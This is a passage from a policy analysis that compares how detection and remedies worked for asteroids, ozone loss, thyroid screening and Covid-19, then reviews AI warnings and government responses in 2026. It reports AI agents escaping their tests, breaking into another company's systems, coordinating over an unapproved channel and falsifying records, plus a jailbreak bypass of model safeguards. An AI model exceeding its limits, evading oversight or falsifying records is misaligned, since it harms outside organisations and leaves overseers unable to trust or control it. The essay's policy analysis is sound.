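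The treatment criterion is a weaker objection to building AI detection first than it looks. Applied to AI, it would mean that governments shouldn't test for a danger until they know what to do about it. People may suffer from learning that they have an incurable disease, but a test doesn't harm an AI model. The criteria also concern offering tests to healthy people, and they don't stop researchers from studying an untreatable disease to find a treatment. And a government that can keep a model off the market already has a crude remedy.

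South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer shows that screening can do harm even when a treatment exists. The national cancer screening programme launched in 1999 did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, and many people had them. Diagnoses rose from 6.3 to 63.4 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2012, according to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*.

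Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, counted cases, complications and deaths among adults. They counted a complication when damage to the vocal cords or to the glands that control calcium was serious enough to need care more than a month after surgery.

| Year | New diagnoses | People with complications from surgery | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
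|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

The extra diagnoses were mostly of small tumours that would never have harmed the patient. If they had caught many deadly cancers early, deaths should have fallen substantially, but they did not. About 93% of diagnosed patients had surgery, and most people who have this operation need to take thyroid hormone for the rest of their lives (Lumley, 2014, *What overdiagnosis looks like*).

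Flat mortality alone doesn't prove that thyroid cancer was overdiagnosed, because early treatment after screening might have offset a real increase in dangerous cancers. Kang and colleagues compared income groups to test this. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000 people, compared with 85 in the poorest fifth. Richer people also had more scans, but fewer diagnoses of lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose. This suggests that the extra thyroid diagnoses came largely from the scans, though it can't rule out some benefit from early treatment.

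Korean specialists tightened their guidelines on biopsies in 2010. Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea began falling after 2012, before a public debate about overdiagnosis started in 2014. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found a possible drawback of screening less. The death rate from thyroid cancer was 0.76 per 1,000 person-years among patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018.

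Some increase in the death rate among patients was inevitable, because fewer people with harmless tumours were being counted as patients. Diagnoses fell by about 45%, and if the same number of patients had died, the rate would have risen only to about 1.4. The rest of the increase may be because researchers followed recent patients for less time, and those with advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis. Doctors may also have begun to miss some dangerous cancers, but Kim and colleagues could not tell, because their data did not show how advanced each cancer was. In the population as a whole, deaths from thyroid cancer kept falling.

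South Korea had an accepted treatment for the tumours it detected, so it met the criterion that people are most likely to cite against AI detection. But doctors lacked a way to tell which tumours were dangerous, and a policy of leaving the others alone. A government could make the same mistake by restricting every AI model that failed a test. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. That false alarm did little harm, but a similar one today could delay a model that millions of people would use.

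AI companies, however, have less incentive to act on a positive test than the Korean hospitals did. Gilbert Welch, one of the researchers who drew attention to the Korean case, said in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that the scans led to profitable further treatment. An AI company loses sales if it acts on a positive test, so companies that interpret their own tests are more likely to dismiss a real danger than to overreact to a false alarm. An agency that needed alarming results to justify its budget could have the opposite bias.

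### Covid-19 and the weeks after the alarm

On December 30, 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals an urgent notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaked, and an international email service that reports disease outbreaks passed on the news the same day. The WHO learned of the cases on December 31. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, and on January 20 China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

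A WHO committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, but could not agree on whether the new coronavirus outbreak was an international emergency. The WHO declared one, its highest level of alarm, on January 30, when fewer than 100 people outside China were known to have the virus and none of them had died.

In January 2020, when scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, nobody had a vaccine or a proven drug against it. Researchers could start work from the genome, and the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine within two days. Testing and manufacturing took much longer. Britain began giving the public the first fully tested vaccine on December 8, almost eleven months after the genome appeared. By then more than 1.5 million people had died of the disease.

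General remedies for Covid-19 were available from the start. Health workers could isolate patients, trace their contacts and check travellers, and governments could limit gatherings. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and recorded only seven deaths from the disease in 2020. South Korea had reformed its outbreak laws after MERS, another deadly coronavirus, reached the country in 2015, and it approved a commercial Covid-19 test on February 4, 2020. Both had some natural advantages (Taiwan is an island, for example), but they also had plans in place and officials who had dealt with an earlier outbreak.

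Many other governments did little for weeks. Italy did not lock down the whole country until March 9, and Britain did not until March 23. An independent panel set up by the WHO to review the response later called February 2020 a lost month. If infections double every five days, they grow 64-fold in 30 days, so a government that waits a month needs much harsher measures to control the outbreak.

The United States and Britain were slow to respond to Covid-19 even though the Global Health Security Index had ranked them first and second in the world for preparedness in October 2019. Both had skilled scientists and good laboratories, although the first American test kits were faulty. An AI testing institute could likewise be excellent and still have little influence on what its government does.

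Governments had some reason to doubt the WHO's alarm. It had declared five earlier emergencies since 2009, including one for a strain of influenza that turned out milder than many had feared, and none had led rich countries to shut down daily life. When the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, it advised against restricting travel or trade, so it was not clearly calling for one of the general remedies.

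International rules required countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency, but the WHO's recommendations on how to respond were not binding. California's SB 53 has a similar gap between reporting and response.

AI resembles a pandemic in how fast the danger can grow and how disruptive the general remedies are. But a virus soon makes people sick, and doctors can count them, while a dangerous AI capability may remain hidden until someone uses it. The company that built the AI may also want to make that capability stronger, whereas almost everyone wants a virus gone. Unlike a virus, a model can recognise when it is being tested.

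### What made the difference

The fields differed in how the threat changed while people monitored it, how much lead time they had, whether they had a general remedy, and who had to act on the warning.

| Danger | How it changes while people watch | Lead time | General remedy | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Hardly at all | Usually decades, but only months for some comets | Evacuating the area, for small impacts | NASA must notify the government at a 1% risk |
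| Ozone loss | Grows over years | Years to decades | Using less of the chemicals | None at first; binding cuts after the treaty |
| Thyroid cancer | Most small tumours grow little or not at all | Often years | Watching the tumour instead of operating | None; hospitals earn money by treating |
| Covid-19 | Doubled within days at first | Weeks | Isolation, distancing and travel checks | Countries had to report, but could ignore advice |
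| AI | Fast, with some sudden jumps | Unknown, possibly months | Delaying or restricting a model | Mostly reporting; the EU also requires developers to reduce serious risks |

Asteroids are the best argument for building detection first, but their threat is slow and predictable, which makes it the least like AI. NASA could probably miss its 2020 deadline by decades without harm. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 200-fold in that time. Even an equally quick response to AI could therefore be designed for models that were long out of date.

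Some of the action on ozone also came before detection. Governments restricted spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, which reduced the damage while scientists kept measuring. This supports using safeguards on AI that are easy to adopt now, while continuing to look for dangers that nobody has predicted.

A general remedy helped only where people used it in time. Taiwan and Italy could both isolate patients and limit gatherings, but Taiwan acted while it had few infections. Doctors in South Korea's thyroid clinics could have begun much earlier to monitor small tumours rather than remove them. The same test results would then have led to far fewer operations.

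Ozone is the only one of the four cases in which countries accepted a binding duty to reduce the danger itself, and it had the best outcome. That doesn't prove the duty caused the success. Countries may have accepted it because they expected substitutes to make the cuts affordable, in which case a similar treaty on AI would be much harder to get. But the duty made it risky for a chemical company to count on governments losing interest, as DuPont had done when it scaled back its research. An AI company that only has to report what it finds would take less risk by doing the same.

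## What followed the AI warnings of 2026

In 2026 companies and governments had to respond to two sets of serious AI warnings. In spring, Anthropic found that a new model could discover thousands of dangerous software flaws. In summer, AI agents from several companies escaped their tests and entered other organisations' systems. Responses took from hours to months, and their speed depended little on how strong the evidence was.

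### Ten thousand flaws and too few people to fix them

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had not released, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Programmers already had a specific remedy, patching each flaw before an attacker found it. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave defenders access first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations took part at the start, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

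By May 22 these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

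Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Far fewer of the flaws in these projects had reached the end of the process.

| Stage reached by May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code |
|---|---|
| The model reported it | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it was real and this serious | 1,094 |
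| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws they received. If the unchecked reports were as reliable as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

Some of this delay was normal. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that the low number of patches also reflected a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

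Until then, finding flaws had been the slow part of software security. Once the model made finding them easy, a faster scanner would mostly have added to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed. Knowing about more flaws still helps maintainers choose which to fix first, but a long list of unpatched flaws is also valuable to anyone who steals it.

Companies that could repair their own code did better, using another Claude model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some of these flaws may have been minor, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 75. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies not having to go through volunteers. The open-source projects had a remedy but lacked the mitigation capacity to use it at this scale. A government could have paid for more of that capacity without knowing anything about Mythos Preview.

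On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including some that run power, water and health services. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). To fix 3,900 flaws in 12 months, open-source maintainers would have to patch 75 a week, as many as they had patched in total by May 22, and to fix them in six months they would have to patch 150 a week.

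### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to publicly release a model with these hacking skills. By June 12 it had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that it called substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Testers, including the British and American governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

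At 5:21 that afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, GovCon Wire reports. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

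Officials imposed a binding general remedy that took effect within hours. They used export controls, so they did not need a new AI law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in how the United States uses such controls.

The evidence for the controls may have been weak. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that the bypass it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have known things it did not share. But the government lifted the controls on June 30, only 18 days later. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Commerce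 Secretary Howard Lutnick, officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Around the time the ban ended, Anthropic set out criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, including how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, and how easily someone could discover it or turn it into a weapon. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks for review. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such criteria before June 12, officials could have checked the Amazon finding against them before deciding on a ban.

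Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### The government's response to the agent incidents

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The main government responses came in autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Step | Main function | Binding on companies? |
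|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | 66 | US–China channel for AI incidents | Detection | No |
| September 29 | 70 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Detection, with a promise to fix problems | No |
| October 4–15 | 75–86 | Super Intelligence Force, which demands immediate disclosure | Detection | No rule so far |
| October 16 | 87 | Ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Both | No |
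| November 16 | 118 | California's suit against OpenAI | Mitigation, through liability | Only if the state wins or OpenAI settles |

"Super intelligence" here just means artificial intelligence. On September 29, President Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI, the federal office that tests models, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

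The channel with China resulted from President Xi Jinping's state visit. Economic officials had already discussed giving each other early warning of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the agreement and said the two governments would hold their next talks on AI in November.

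A hotline could help if agents from one country spread through computers in the other, because officials would know whom to call. It also avoids some of the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, since a government can report an accident without revealing how capable its companies' best models are. But the two governments announced only that they would communicate, not what either would do after receiving a warning.

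Four days later, executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord with Trump. It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
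3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Most of this is detection, and much of it is reviewing other people's checks. That could still have helped at OpenAI, where staff missed or failed to act on early signs of trouble. But the accord lets each company decide what counts as a problem and when it has fixed it.

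Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open whether the measures might later become law. The pledge might already have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it is unclear whether breaking a promise made at the White House would count as deception.

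The commission's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force's first case was the Anthropic model that had filed visa applications on a real government website. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

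At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks and put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to report incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). So the government had demanded immediate reports before building the system to receive them, and had not set a penalty for late reports.

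### Useful safeguards that nobody has to adopt

The next day, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the most practical advice on mitigation that autumn. Its ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both seem to fit, although neither triggered a report under California's SB 53. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking don't count, because the agencies treat them as instructed. The agencies also define near misses, which most of California's categories leave out.

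Several of the practices would make an incident less likely or less harmful:

- Give agents access only to the systems and information they need.
- Let them connect only to approved parts of a network.
- Restrict communication between agents to intended channels.
- Build a way to stop them quickly.
- Check the containment again before restarting them.

The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. OpenAI's agents had used an unapproved message board to coordinate their attack, so the third practice addresses a weakness that the break-in exposed.

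The federal guidance is voluntary and largely recommends ordinary computer security measures, many of which developers could have taken before July. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the places where companies test models.

Hoefer notes that, under the practices, companies should also keep logs that agents can't tamper with. Such logs would help future investigators, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records.

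The agencies published all this 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a federal document. They had a head start, because more than 400 people had attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents on May 14, two months before the break-in. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the work grew out of a July 2025 White House directive. This modestly supports Winter and Bullock's argument that governments should build expertise before they know exactly what they will need it for.

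California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Of the five steps in the table, only the lawsuit could force a company to pay for an incident or change its behaviour. A court may take years to decide the case, but other developers might tighten their security sooner to avoid a similar suit.

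The suit may also make companies more reluctant to invite outside investigators, as OpenAI did with METR, because a plaintiff could use the investigators' findings. Other developers would then have fewer findings to learn from.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from an open-weight model

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it kept the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict access to it, so it has to put any safeguards in place before release.

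Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, instead of the 57.5 points it would have risen without the removal, so the safeguard took away about a sixth of the increase. If the two models had come out six months apart and the score had risen steadily, that would equal roughly a one-month delay. The safeguard looks more effective when measured by failures, because it doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who needs several steps in a row to work might notice the difference.

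The removal probably had a limited effect because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can program well can often find security flaws, even if its training data included little about attacks. Removing programming material too would ruin the model for most of its users. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from what customers want, so Moonshot's result is only weak evidence about how well filtering would work for other dangers.

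How long the protection will last is also uncertain, though filtering material out before training seems to hold up better than removing knowledge afterwards. Moonshot released the model on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, so outsiders had 12 days to test it before anyone could download a permanent copy.

Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a lower score in a very competitive market. It kept its lead anyway: the model was still the best open-weight model on December 3, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). But the case shows how quickly general progress can overwhelm a safeguard. Network defenders faced an open-weight model far better at hacking than the last one, even though the drop from 90.5% to 81%, viewed alone, would look like a successful mitigation.

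### How much time restricted access buys

If a company keeps a dangerous model away from the public, defenders have until someone else releases a similar one to prepare. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models overall. Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

The longer figure, six to seven months, applies to Mythos Preview. Counted from April 7, that period ended between early October and early November, so an open-weight model with similar hacking skills could have arrived by the time Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's figure is an average that may not fit this case. Unreleased models may also be further ahead than the public ones, which would give defenders more time.

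The water and power companies that joined on June 2 had already lost eight weeks. If the lead was six and a half months, they had less than five months left to find the flaws in their systems, get patches written and install them. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes it would take up most of that time, and all of a three-month lead.

Restricted access is therefore most useful to an organisation that can start work on the first day. A government could help hospitals and utilities use more of their head start by deciding in advance which of them would get access to such a model, and by paying people to help them patch their systems.

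Legislation takes much longer. The table compares some intervals from 2026 with the growth in METR's time horizons, assuming the horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Interval | Length | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Fable 5 | 18 days | 1.1-fold |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the federal practices | 87 days | 1.7-fold |
| Task force's period for deciding on policy | 120 days | 2.1-fold |
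| Open-weight lag in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | about 3.5-fold |
| A one-year legislative process | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Illinois governor's signature to the first required audits | about 18 months | about 30-fold |

New York's reporting duties start on January 1, 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, but its annual independent audits begin only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, they will reach about 350 hours by the start of 2028, or nearly nine weeks of a skilled person's work.

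These figures mostly describe software tasks, and danger may not grow at the same rate. A law can also take effect slowly without being outdated. Illinois will require audits of whatever frontier models exist in 2028, so legislators did not have to predict what those models would be able to do. The delay also gives auditors the time they need to hire staff and work out what to look for. The main problem is that models could become far more capable before the audits start, while companies have no duty under that law to let an outsider check them.

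### Did the warnings lead to action?

The case that the 2026 warnings led to action is strongest for the federal government. In January 2025 Trump revoked the order requiring companies to report large training runs, and he later resisted calls for new AI safety rules. Yet within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, his administration had agreed on a hotline with China, obtained the accord, set up the task force and published the ten practices. It had done much less in response to researchers' years of warnings that humans might lose control of AI systems. Mascellino links the accord's wording about models that hack other systems to incidents that three signatories had disclosed.

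The incidents were one of several causes. NIST had begun its work in May. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules for weeks before the agreement with China. Xi's visit gave both governments an occasion to announce something.

Argument had also achieved more than this reading suggests. California and New York passed their AI laws before the summer's incidents, and Illinois legislators almost certainly wrote theirs before OpenAI's disclosure, since the governor signed it in July. All three laws are binding. The incidents did move the federal administration, which argument had failed to persuade, but only to adopt voluntary measures.

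The other reading is that the warnings mostly led to more detection. The hotline, the accord and the task force's demand are mainly ways to learn about problems. Hoefer defends putting detection first, arguing that policymakers need a shared description of what went wrong before they can decide what to do about it. This is a good argument for incidents whose causes are unclear, but it is less persuasive for the security practices, because the agencies already knew enough to write them down. A government that can advise developers to restrict what their agents can access could also require them to do so.

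Federal officials took Fable 5 offline within hours over what Anthropic described as a minor bypass that had done no known harm, but they responded with voluntary guidance after hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. One likely reason is that officials could use export controls to restrict who used a model, while they had no equally convenient power over how a company tests one. If so, the responses depended more on which laws already existed than on how serious the warnings were. Better detection would not correct that, but Congress could by deciding in advance when officials may halt a model's tests as well as its release.

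Critics and some companies both want Congress to act. Amodei welcomed the hotline and saw the accord as a step towards embedded evaluators, but still called for legislation. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". Both oppose a federal law that would broadly prevent states from regulating frontier AI. Most binding duties on American developers come from state laws, so a weak federal law that replaced them could leave the country with less detection and less mitigation than now.

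Leiserson, a cybersecurity specialist at the Institute for Security and Technology, was also still asking for "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" in testimony to two House subcommittees. The think tank had posted Leiserson's *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026) by December 2. The task force has until February 12, 2027, when its 120 days run out, to decide whether any of the ten practices should be compulsory. That date is almost seven months after OpenAI's disclosure.
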